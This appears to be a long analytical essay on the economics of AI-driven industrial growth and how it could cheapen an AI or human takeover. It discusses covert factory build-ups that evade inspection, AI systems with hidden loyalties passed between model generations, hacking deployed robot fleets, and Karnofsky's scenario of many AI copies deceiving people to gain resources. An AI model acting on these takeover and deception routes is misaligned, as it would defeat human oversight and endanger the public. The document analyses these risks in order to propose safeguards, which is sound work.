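Binder avoids the problem of the missing power stations by counting every industry. His data come from input-output tables, which show how much each sector of an economy buys from the others in a given year (IIOA, *Archives Exhibition Guide*). The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, and that military planners then used them to study how fast industry could remobilise.

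The mathematician John von Neumann supplied the other half of the method in the late 1930s with what *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes as a simple linear model of optimal growth. He wanted to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy could grow if it made everything it used. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* defines this rate as the largest number ρ for which the economy can produce at least ρ times as much of every good as it takes in. Because this must hold for every good, the one in shortest supply limits the growth rate.

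A hypothetical economy with only robots and machine tools shows how to find the rate. In this economy, nothing wears out, nobody consumes anything, and materials are free.

| To make, each year | Robots needed at work | Machine tools needed at work |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | 1 | 0.25 |
| One machine tool | 1 | 1 |

Let R be the number of robots and M the number of machine tools. On a steady path, both grow at the same rate g, so the economy makes gR robots and gM tools a year. If all of them are in use:

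R = gR + gM

M = 0.25gR + gM

Dividing the first equation by gR gives M/R = 1/g − 1. Dividing the second by gM gives 1/g − 1 = 0.25 × R/M. Multiplying the two results gives (1/g − 1)² = 0.25, so 1/g is 1.5 and g is two thirds. (The other solution would require a negative number of tools.) M/R is therefore 0.5, which means the economy needs two robots for every machine tool. With 200 robots and 100 tools, it makes 133 robots and 67 tools a year. If new machines start work at once, the number of robots and tools doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.667, or 1.04 years. If they start only at the end of the year in which they were made, doubling takes 1.36 years.

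The ratio of robots to machine tools matters as much as their total number. If the same economy began with 280 robots and only 20 machine tools, most of the robots would have nothing to do. If every tool first made more tools, the economy would take nearly two years to reach 140 tools and would make no robots in that time. An army buyer who counted only robots would think the industry had stalled while it was building the tools it needed to grow.

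For a real economy, Binder solves the same problem with hundreds of goods. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses an equation of this form:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A gives the materials each industry uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of output. The calculation finds the largest g at which every industry produces enough for all the others.

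### Binder's result

Binder concludes that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year. There are 402 industries in his article and 398 in the technical series. He measures physical output because prices would be misleading when machines make everything, including more machines.

An automated economy would grow this fast mainly because it would reinvest much more of its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what the American economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there wouldn't be enough workers to staff them. In the fastest-growing automated economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%.

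The following figures from the series assume that plants run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing replace workers at a price | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
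| Buildings take 6 months to enter use, equipment 1 month | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder also finds short doubling times outside America. With coarser data and the assumption that labour is free, the estimates range from about 1.0 years for France and Finland to 1.8 for Germany. They exclude Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data give implausibly fast growth.

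In the two-sector economy, making a robot ten times as hard to build would stretch the doubling time from one year to about seven. The effect is much smaller in Binder's economy, where robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, because most of the effort goes into metals, machines and buildings. According to his series, if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time at today's running hours would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Growth would still be very fast, but after six years the economy would be about seven times its original size instead of 32 times. His article therefore goes too far in saying that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

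### A slow start

An annual doubling assumes an economy that already has the right mix of machines, which no country has. Binder therefore models the transition from today's American economy in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, keeping people's living standards at least constant. Machinery and metals could double within months. Among the essential industries, electricity and other utilities grow slowest because the economy already uses so much energy and power plants are expensive. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

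With realistic delays and saving, utilities take about four to five years to double and roughly half as long to double again. Robot numbers grow faster, from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run around the clock.

Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Robots and weapons use many of the same motors, metals and machine tools as new factories, so an army bought on the open market might become more expensive in the early years of an industrial explosion.

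Binder also gives a simpler model, in which investors build a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they put a share s of the existing economy's yearly output into it, the sector matches the rest of the economy after:

Years = (1 / g) × ln(1 + g × v / s)

Here g is the sector's own growth rate and v is the value of capital it needs for each dollar of yearly output. Investing 13% of output, about what America now spends on physical capital, gives a wait of about five years, while investing 0.1% gives about twelve. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the investment, cutting the investment by a factor of ten adds only about three years if g is 0.7.

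The formula works at any scale only because it assumes that a tiny economy can do everything a large one does, so it may overstate the advantage to an AI or a small group of plotters. Half a chip plant cannot make half as many chips. A group with $10 million of machines would need nearly 12 doublings to own $35 billion worth, the cost of materials for a million humanoids. For most of that time, it would have to buy chips, steel and bearings from outside. Its suppliers could refuse to sell, and once it became one of their largest customers, it could grow no faster than they did.

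### From factories to military power

Davidson and Hadshar write that a faster industrial explosion would allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. They also think a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world.

Binder argues that a state with an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. It would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers, so a country with a small population could field more firepower than a much larger one. A head start would matter more as growth sped up. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this need helps keep them accountable. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", whose rulers can ignore their people because they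 live off oil revenue.

Neither work calculates the price of an army, and the growth rates don't apply unchanged to an owner who is building one, because robots working as guards don't produce anything. In Binder's calculation, an economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months, and weapons, like houses, count as consumption rather than reinvestment.

Someone who wanted the largest possible army by a certain date would therefore build factories first. Economists call the general result the turnpike theorem. Over a long enough period, the best plan is to put the economy on its fastest growth path, stay there, and switch to the desired product only near the end. Suppose an industry can make 100 units in its first year and doubles its capacity every year if it reinvests everything. An owner who spends half of each year's output on weapons and reinvests the rest has 659 units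 of weapons after five years, while one who makes only factories and industrial robots for four years and only weapons in the fifth has 1,600.

The second plan leaves its owner poorly armed for four years, and refitting factories to make weapons would take part of the fifth year. But the plan is much harder to recognise, because its factories look like any other manufacturer's.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a build-up. In the version where companies and countries keep racing, America and China set up special economic zones for robot factories in 2028. *AI 2027* notes that America makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. By the middle of the year, the projected output of humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly machines is a million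 units a month. That is far quicker than Binder's transition, partly because superintelligent AI directs the work in the scenario, while Binder assumes AI no better than people.

In 2030 the scenario's AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors. The robots are useful to it mainly for upkeep once people are gone. The scenario shows how a civilian build-up could precede a takeover, but its production figures are projections, so they aren't evidence that real factories would grow that fast.

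### If AI cannot do all the work

All these growth rates assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Binder defines as AI able to do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He says that current systems are not close to it and that he has failed to automate his own job. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. A commentator who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because an input-output table can show how fast an automated economy would grow, but not whether anyone will automate one.

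Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the skills to run robots, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He thinks robot hardware has been good enough for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones. But industrial arms could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance.

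Binder responds to doubts like Lee's about robot hands by pointing out that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Most also had a healthy hand, so the example doesn't prove that two hooks would be enough, but it suggests that intelligence can make up for a great deal of clumsiness. Binder also expects engineers to redesign tools and factories so that the work no longer requires hands.

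He is less worried about a few tasks that machines can't do. If one task in 20 still requires people, workers replaced by robots elsewhere can do it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. By this reasoning, Lee's leftover human jobs, at 1% to 5% of the work, would allow output to grow 20- to 100-fold. The workers would have to be in the right places with the right skills, which is hardest to arrange in an industry like chipmaking.

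However, an AI attempting a takeover would still depend on people who can refuse to work, even if they did only the remaining 5% of the work. Automated industry could therefore make an army very cheap for a government whose workers cooperate, years before an AI could run that industry against everyone's wishes.

### Production methods and delays

Binder's use of 2017 methods probably makes his growth estimate too low. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive, so they bought many machines to save a few workers. They also built offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that a robot workforce wouldn't need. In the third part of his series, he removes such costs, allows for cheaper and less durable equipment, and lets some industries return to older methods. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could suit a robot economy better than a 2017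 mill with five workers and much more machinery. With these changes, his central estimate becomes a doubling every four to eight months.

This faster figure is less reliable. Binder calls the analysis a grab bag of effects, each with its own uncertainties. Some of the comparisons across decades use inflation-adjusted sales instead of physical quantities, and nobody has run a modern industry this way.

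Construction delays also matter more as growth speeds up. If output would grow at a rate *a* with no delay, and new equipment takes τ years to enter use, the actual growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−g × τ)

With *a* at 1 and a delay of half a year, the doubling time is about 12 months, compared with 8 months without the delay. Making capital twice as productive, so that *a* is 2, would halve the doubling time in an economy without delays, but with the half-year delay the doubling time falls only from 12 months to about 7. Construction time could therefore still limit an AI's growth even if it greatly improved its factories. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build a large plant in three to six months, while the fastest builds now take about six.

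New research can also speed up growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, which would undercut forecasts of explosive growth from research that speeds up further research. This weakens Davidson and Hadshar's expectation of ever-shorter doubling times but doesn't affect Binder's annual doubling, because he assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers.

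### Chips and energy

A reader commenting on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of the first part of Binder's series, suggests that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that more production can compensate for long lead times. The reader still doubts that even very large spending can rapidly expand such a complex industry. Binder concedes that his data might hide the problem inside a larger sector.

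The number of chips the economy needs is also uncertain. Binder uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 1 petaflop per second (a thousand trillion calculations per second) is enough to match a human brain. On that basis, a $425,000 server with its share of a data centre can replace more than a hundred workers. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, and Binder's pessimistic case covers only a tenfold increase in the computing power needed. He accepts that a thousandfold increase could be a strong drag on growth, though he doesn't expect the drag to last, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

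Energy is a firmer limit, since the stock of power plants grows slowly even in Binder's best case. Metals shouldn't be a serious obstacle, because mining is a small part of the economy and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. But Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal could last much longer, but relying on it would cause catastrophic climate change.

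With projected 2030 costs and plants running around the clock, an economy running on nuclear power would double in about 1.4 years, and one running on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double in about 1.5. Those figures leave out construction delays and consumption. A commenter objects that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agrees. In his article, he estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

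An AI building in secret may have more trouble with energy than with robots. It could spread robot workshops across many ordinary buildings, but it could not easily hide the electric grid that a national-scale industry needs.

### Political permission

Binder expects regulation to slow automation but doubts that it could stop it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and would be hugely profitable. If one American state banned robots, factories would move to another. If America banned them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, it would have to extend to every other country.

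Another commenter asks who would buy the output of an economy that doubles so quickly. Someone replies that the same rivalry could create the demand, because countries could spend the output on an arms race, which has no natural limit. If that happened, military demand would drive the factories' growth from the start, and their owners would not need to convert them in secret.

Authoritarian governments may find it easier to push such a programme through. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether such governments could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. An authoritarian government could order people to consume less and reinvest more, but in Binder's transition model, saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the transition any further, because the industries that make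 machines can't expand any faster.

A government could allow robots in mines and car plants but forbid AI systems to control weapons, and inspect for violations. How well that would work depends on when the violations begin. If an owner follows the turnpike plan, inspectors will find nothing illegal for years, and by the time the first weapons appear, the factories may be able to produce an army faster than a court can order them to stop.

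## The case that a takeover would not have to pay for an army

Coup plotters rarely pay for the armies they use, although the arguments about expense and about automated industry both assume that anyone who wants an army has to pay for it. A military coup normally relies on soldiers and weapons that the government was already paying for, and Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. If governments and firms buy AI-controlled machines for their own reasons, someone who wants to seize power only has to gain control of them. Robot prices are little help in estimating how hard that would be.

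Governments have strong reasons to buy autonomous weapons. Forethought expects AI to speed up military research so much that a country without them would fear falling behind, and warnings about coups may sound too speculative to stop the purchase. The Pentagon's request for $53.6 billion shows how large a force taxpayers might fund, though the money was not intended for a takeover.

### Four ways to get control

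In their Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. All except a private build-up require the state to have already deployed autonomous weapons.

| Route | Who pays for the machines | What the plotters still need |
|---|---|---|
| Machines loyal to one leader | Taxpayers | Enough political power to remove checks on the leader's orders |
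| Hidden loyalties | Taxpayers | Control over AI development, and a way to pass inspections |
| Seizing deployed machines | Taxpayers | Far better hacking abilities than the defenders have |
| A privately built force | Investors and customers, or taxpayers if an official misuses procurement | Weapons, and time before the government steps in |

A head of state would have to spend the least on a takeover, because the state already funds its military. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping their use legal. If designers kept that arrangement when machines replaced soldiers, an illegal order would no longer pass through anyone who could refuse it. A leader could argue that the commander-in-chief should command the robots, and a war scare could rush the decision to allow it.

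Discussing the report with the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said this plan is so obvious that it doesn't require a brilliant AI strategist. He thinks an American robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out. The main obstacle is political, because other officials can also see what such an army could do.

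An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. Forethought imagines the chief executive of an AI company replacing its researchers with obedient AI systems and telling them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and eventually one designs or operates weapons. By the time the military inspects those weapons, the loyalty may have been introduced several generations earlier. Adding it costs little compared with an army, because the company would be training the AI anyway.

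Forethought wrote in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because it takes a lot of technical work and the deception developers could train into AI systems at the time was basic and easy to find. The danger grows if AI takes over the development work, so that fewer people see it, or if the leading company's AI is much better than the auditors'.

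Outsiders might also take control by hacking many machines at once, using some and disabling others. Forethought considers this plausible if a few people have much stronger cyber capabilities than everyone else and most military machines share the same weaknesses. Shared weaknesses are likely if one company's AI designed most of the machines in a hurry. Having a larger army would then offer little protection, because one flaw could expose 100,000 machines as easily as 1,000. But the hackers' control may not last. If the defenders restored their systems after a day, the hackers would lose their army and have no way to replace it.

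Building a private force is the route most like paying for an ordinary army, but investors and customers can fund it without knowing what it is for. Forethought compares a company that dominates automated industry to Britain, whose early industrial lead helped it conquer territory around the world. Britain's industrial power was spread across thousands of firms, but a single company might control an automated industry. Antitrust cases can take years, and the company might grow too strong to break up in that time. Forethought thinks a chief executive who secretly built weapons from the start would run a greater risk and be less likely to succeed. Thousands of privately owned automated tanks would alarm any defence ministry, even one that wasn't worried about AI.

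People who take power in any of these ways may not keep it. Forethought warns that plotters could use AI systems that only appear to share their goals and that might later seize power for themselves. In that case, taxpayers would have paid for the AI's army, and a human usurper would already have removed the safeguards.

### Have a few battalions been enough?

Forethought's evidence that a few battalions can be enough comes from *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. It describes coups staged by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981, all groups much smaller than a battalion. In other cases, Joseph Mobutu took the capital of the Congo with 200 men in 1960, and 500 soldiers from Ghana's army of 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966.

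Gabon is a poor example of success, because the 150 men were enough to take power but not to keep it once a stronger force intervened. Forethought dates the coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964. The plotters captured President Léon M'ba, the radio station and the airport without firing a shot, and the Gabonese public did not rise against them. French paratroopers restored M'ba about two days later. Ruth First, writing about coups in Africa, cites Gabon as a case of outside powers reinstating a government that forces inside the country had already toppled.

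The examples also don't show how often small coups work, because Forethought picked successful ones. Nearly half of coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, but that figure covers attempts of every size. Most of the small coups took place in young states with small armies, such as Gabon, whose army had about 600 men. Forethought notes that military coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The fact that tiny forces have sometimes taken power therefore doesn't show that a few battalions could take Washington.

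Davidson takes his explanation for small coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already won. They may announce victory on the radio, or gather the senior generals, tell them that everyone has agreed, and see whether anyone objects. A general who dislikes the coup may keep quiet because the others are quiet. Davidson told Filan that if plotters secretly controlled 10% of a military's AI systems and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough.

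This explanation may not apply to machines, which don't fear ending up on the losing side. If their designers tell them to do nothing whenever the law is unclear, they will stay out of a coup more reliably than frightened soldiers would. A radio announcement won't change the behaviour of machines that have been told to defend the legislature. The number of machines a coup needs could therefore depend heavily on a rule that someone wrote years earlier for a different kind of emergency.

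Who owns the machines also matters. If army robots surround a parliament, people may conclude that the army supports the coup. A company's robots would suggest that it does not, and might prompt the army to intervene. A force seized from the army could therefore be more useful than a privately built one of the same size.

### Starting without robots

An AI acting for itself might not need machines at the start. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they were numerous and worked together. On his assumptions, the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and use it to run more copies.

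The AI systems could also recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. Those people would rent buildings and servers in their own names, giving the systems a base that the authorities might not recognise. Meanwhile, firms and armies would keep connecting AI to robots and weapons because doing so is useful. Karnofsky compares this stage to the period before a revolution, when rebels avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. The AI systems would then seize existing equipment, build their own from a protected base, or use another weapon such as a pathogen.

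Karnofsky's argument depends on the AI systems wanting to defeat humanity and cooperating across companies and countries. If they don't cooperate, some of them could help people find and shut down the others. They would also need physical force at some point, unless they used a pathogen or could frighten people into obeying. But the argument does show that an AI with no robots or money could still be dangerous, since it could get both from people who don't know what they are helping to build.

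Hired people could also provide the force, but they would be expensive. Guarding 1,000 posts day and night in eight-hour shifts takes at least 3,000 people. At an illustrative $100,000 each, their wages would total $300 million a year, nearly three times the $107 million a year it costs to run the 1,000 machines in the earlier example. The plotters wouldn't have to buy anything first, though, and they could promise to pay their helpers out of the treasury after they won. But any of the 3,000 could refuse an order or tell the police.

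Borrowing a force has precedents. Davidson mentions that a fruit company once arranged a military coup in a poor country to protect its business. Filan brings up Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries marched towards Moscow before he gave up. Davidson doesn't know of an arms manufacturer that has staged a coup itself. One reason he gives is that weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and loyal to the law. The other is that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one or two companies supplied the AI for all of the weapons, few or no other firms would have to join the plot.

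### Turning workers into soldiers

So far, most of the machines to seize have been weapons. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) argues that civilian robots are also a potential military force, because a general-purpose machine needs only new software and the right equipment to move from a warehouse to security work or combat support. A country that used tens of millions of robots in its economy would have a potential force larger than any human army in history.

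Some armies have already adapted commercial designs. The US Marine Corps has tested four-legged robots carrying remotely operated weapons and an anti-tank rocket launcher. China's military showed a four-legged robot with a rifle during an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. Several armies have modified four-legged robots made by Unitree, which says it did not authorise the changes and does not support lethal use. These examples show that engineers can put weapons on commercial robots, but the armies had time and workshops and modified small numbers of machines, and none of them quickly converted a fleet that was already in use.

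RethinkX also cites the American car plants that switched to making tanks and aircraft during the Second World War. This is good evidence that civilian factories can make weapons. It is weaker evidence that products already in use can be converted into weapons, because the plants built new tanks and aircraft rather than converting cars already on the road.

RethinkX says it uses "army" to mean the capacity for one. Somebody would still have to take the robots from their private owners and give them weapons, protection against damage and secure communications. These caveats weaken its claim that the workforce could change roles "in an afternoon". Software might change that quickly, but plotters who seized 1,000 humanoids would still have to buy weapons and armour and get them to warehouses around the country. A delivery of rifles to a warehouse is easier to recognise than a delivery of robots.

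Unarmed robots could still help a usurper by moving supplies, blocking roads, repairing military machines or keeping power stations running during a strike. Forethought expects AI workers to make strikes and civil disobedience much less effective, which may be a greater danger than the use of civilian robots as soldiers.

### Why more machines could mean a cheaper takeover

Physical automation could therefore make a takeover cheaper even if the price of a robot never fell. If a plan needs N machines and S suitable machines exist, the plotters have to gain control of at least this share:

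Share needed = N / S

A plan that needs 1,000 humanoids would have to capture 6.25% of the roughly 16,000 made in 2025, but only 0.01% if there were 10 million. Buying 1,000 would cost the same in both cases if the price didn't change. So without a fall in price, other people buying more robots would help someone who means to seize an army but not someone who has to build one.

The larger stock helps plotters less against other machines. If they control 10% of a military's robots and the rest are ready to fight them, their robots are outnumbered nine to one whether the military has 10,000 or 10 million. A small share is useful mainly when the other robots do not fight, or when the opponents are people with little protection.

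### Suppliers, commanders and off-switches

The obvious response is to prevent any single person or company from controlling enough machines for a takeover. Forethought recommends that militaries buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, and that those suppliers use AI from several independent developers. If every supplier used the same AI to design its weapons, a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to all the weapons.

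Buying robots from more suppliers could make a coup easier unless the robots outside the plot are ready to resist it. Suppose, for illustration, that an army buys equal numbers of robots from each of five suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 10% chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter. If the plotter needs machines from at least three suppliers, the chance of success is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if the army had a single supplier. But if a fifth of the army is enough because the other robots do nothing, the plotter needs only one compromised supplier, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

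Coup researchers have studied a similar arrangement among human forces, which De Bruin calls counterbalancing. A leader sets up presidential guards, militias or armed police outside the regular chain of command. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that this makes coups less likely to succeed. She looked closely at 16 attempts, 12 of which failed, and found that the threat of armed resistance mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating a plot across separate forces.

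In her account, these forces resist partly because a new regime might disband them. Robots have no jobs to lose, so separate robot forces would lack that motive unless their human commanders had it or their designers gave them firm orders to resist. Sharing control among several people may therefore matter more than having several kinds of robot. Forethought suggests sending orders through several officials, or requiring approval from several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto the orders.

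Counterbalancing has its own dangers. De Bruin found that coup attempts were more likely in the year after a leader created a new force, although leaders who already expect a coup may be more likely to create one. The increase was clear for militias and intelligence services, but not for presidential guards or militarised police. An armed rival force also makes a coup attempt more likely to lead to civil war. In the Dominican Republic, the 1963 coup was bloodless, but the 1965 coup turned into a civil war. Machines that were ready to fight each other over the constitution would carry a similar risk.

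Forethought also recommends a human-controlled remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. Such a switch could stop a coup, but it could also help one if the wrong person held it. A head of state who controlled 10% of the machines and could switch off the other 90% would meet the conditions Davidson describes. Control of the switch therefore needs to be shared as carefully as the power to give orders.

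Another approach is to train military AI to obey the law and refuse to join a coup. Done well, this could make an automated army harder to misuse than a human one, because machines wouldn't comply out of fear. The difficulty is the unclear cases that coups tend to produce, such as a disputed election or two officials who each claim to be president. A leader may find a loophole if the machines follow the letter of the law, and a committee could stage the coup itself if they follow its interpretation. Forethought proposes testing the rules in advance against a very large number of strange and controversial cases.

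Forethought argues that what machines can do matters more than what their owner intends, so a fleet of civilian robots that plotters could quickly convert should have safeguards similar to an army's. These safeguards would cover the warehouse robots in RethinkX's example and would be unpopular with firms that bought them to move goods.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still thinks they would help, because many people seize power only when they see an easy chance, and some protections are hard for one person to undo. For example, a government can't rewrite an AI company's terms of service on its own. The safeguards have to be in place before the robots are widespread, because afterwards the person whose approval is needed may already command them.

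### Keeping power afterwards

Taking a capital is not enough to hold a country, as the plotters in Gabon found out. Holding a country for years takes a much larger force and the cooperation of the people who run things. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers were part of the society they ruled, and the country could not function well without everyone else's help.

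Davidson thinks advanced AI could replace civil servants, workers and even the usurper's own allies. But replacing them would require far more automation than the coup itself. A leader might have enough loyal machines to disperse a protest many years before machines could run the hospitals, ports and power grid. During that period, a general strike could still make the country ungovernable.

The army would also depend on people if human mechanics still repaired the robots, and those mechanics could walk out. In Lee's pessimistic example, a robot breaks down about once a week. If breakdowns happened at random, only about 14% of the robots would still be working after two weeks without repairs. More reliable robots would last longer, and robots that could repair each other would remove much of the mechanics' power.

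A usurper who already holds office may be able to avoid this kind of confrontation. Davidson expects a president with a loyal robot army to use as little force as possible, because it helps if people still see the government as legitimate. The president could ignore one legal limit at a time and send drones to clear the streets when people protested. Most officials and mechanics would keep going to work, and there might never be a day when it was obvious that they should stop.

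## What military drones and robots cost in 2026

A drone that crashes into its target can cost as little as $400, while an uncrewed combat aircraft costs about $25 million. The price of an AI-controlled army therefore depends mainly on which machines are in it, but also on who buys them. The Pentagon pays about ten times as much as Ukraine for an FPV drone, partly because of rules that plotters, or an AI buying in secret, could ignore.

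The figures below are purchase prices from orders and budgets, makers' advertised prices, or estimates from analysts, journalists and a bank.

| Class | Price of one | Kind of figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | $400–500 in Ukraine; about $5,000 for the Pentagon | Analyst's estimate; planned purchase price | April 2026; September 2026 |
| Longer-range attack weapon | $30,000–35,000 for a Russian Lancet; about $300,000 for a low-cost American cruise missile | Analyst's estimate; budget request | August 2026; April 2026 |
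| Armed ground vehicle | No separate price in the Pentagon's 2027 drone request | – | April 2026 |
| Quadruped | From about $1,600 | Maker's price for a consumer model | 2023 |
| Humanoid | $13,500 for a Unitree G1; $35,000 for the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid; $90,000–100,000 to build a Western one | Maker's price; bank's estimate; production cost | March 2026 |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | About $25 million | Journalist's estimate from the Air Force budget | 2026 |
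| Crewed combat aircraft | About $127 million for an F-35 | Budget request | April 2026 |

### Flying weapons

The FPV drones that destroy tanks in Ukraine cost $400 to $500, according to Laird (2026) in *Strategic Assessment*. The Lancet flies further and carries its own targeting computer. It costs $30,000 to $35,000, and its newest export version has a range of 45 kilometres, according to Ruzic (2026) in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*.

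For longer distances, the US Air Force wants $300 million for up to 1,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to the Defense Department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). That comes to $300,000 each if the Air Force gets all 1,000, although part of the money would expand production.

Uncrewed aircraft can still be expensive. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and strike drone with a pilot on the ground, costs more than $30 million, according to Ruzic. The Air Force's newest uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), will fly alongside crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* calculates that the nearly $1 billion would buy around 40 if the price fell below $25 million each. That sum also covers initial spare parts, so the price of the aircraft alone is hard to isolate. The whole programme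 gets $2.58 billion in the Department of War's *FY2027 Weapons*. Dividing that by 40 gives $64 million per aircraft, which is presumably higher because the total includes development work that later aircraft will share.

The crewed F-35 is still much more expensive. The Pentagon wants 53 more for $6.7 billion, or $127 million each. The 2027 spending bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds five of the Air Force version for $704 million, or $141 million each. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the F-35 programme office has confirmed that the fighter's acquisition cost is rising.

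A $25 million uncrewed jet costs about a fifth as much as an F-35, though the two aircraft don't do the same job. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a larger saving, of 10- to 100-fold.

### Robots on the ground

Unitree launched its Go2 quadruped in 2023 at a starting price of $1,600. To arm one, a buyer would have to add a weapon, a mount and a secure radio, any of which could cost more than the robot.

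*More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Unitree's G1 humanoid ships for $13,500. That is less than half of Bank of America's $35,000 figure for the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid, but the G1 is small, at about 1.3 metres tall. The humanoids that Western companies are now trying out cost $90,000 to $100,000 each to build, so Todd's $100,000 is still a fair price for a buyer who can't use Chinese machines.

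Such a buyer would also struggle to find enough humanoids. American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. At that rate, supplying the 1,000-machine army in the earlier example would take more than two years.

None of these robots can replace a soldier yet. AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten everyday tasks, according to Stanford researchers cited by Vision of Humanity. China is training robots for combat in dedicated centres, but Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on military hardware at Airbus, expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight.

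Ukraine already uses wheeled and tracked robots for some of this work. Laird describes the Termit, which carries 300 kilograms of supplies through areas where people would come under fire. Other robots bring back the wounded. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv attacked Russian positions using only FPV drones and ground robots. When a robot carrying more than 20 kilograms of explosive approached a wrecked dugout, the Russian soldiers there surrendered. The attack shows that a force can take a position without sending infantry, but it doesn't show that a force can hold one without them.

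Ground robots are also hard to price from public documents. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request puts them in the same purchase line as aircraft, boats and submarines, and further details are classified.

### Why the Pentagon pays more

The Pentagon now pays about $5,000 for the kind of drone that Ukraine buys for $400 to $500, roughly ten times as much. An article for the Hoover Institution contrasts $500 commercial drones with $50,000 American military drones, but it gives no source for either price, and its author says his analysis and chart came from four chatbots.

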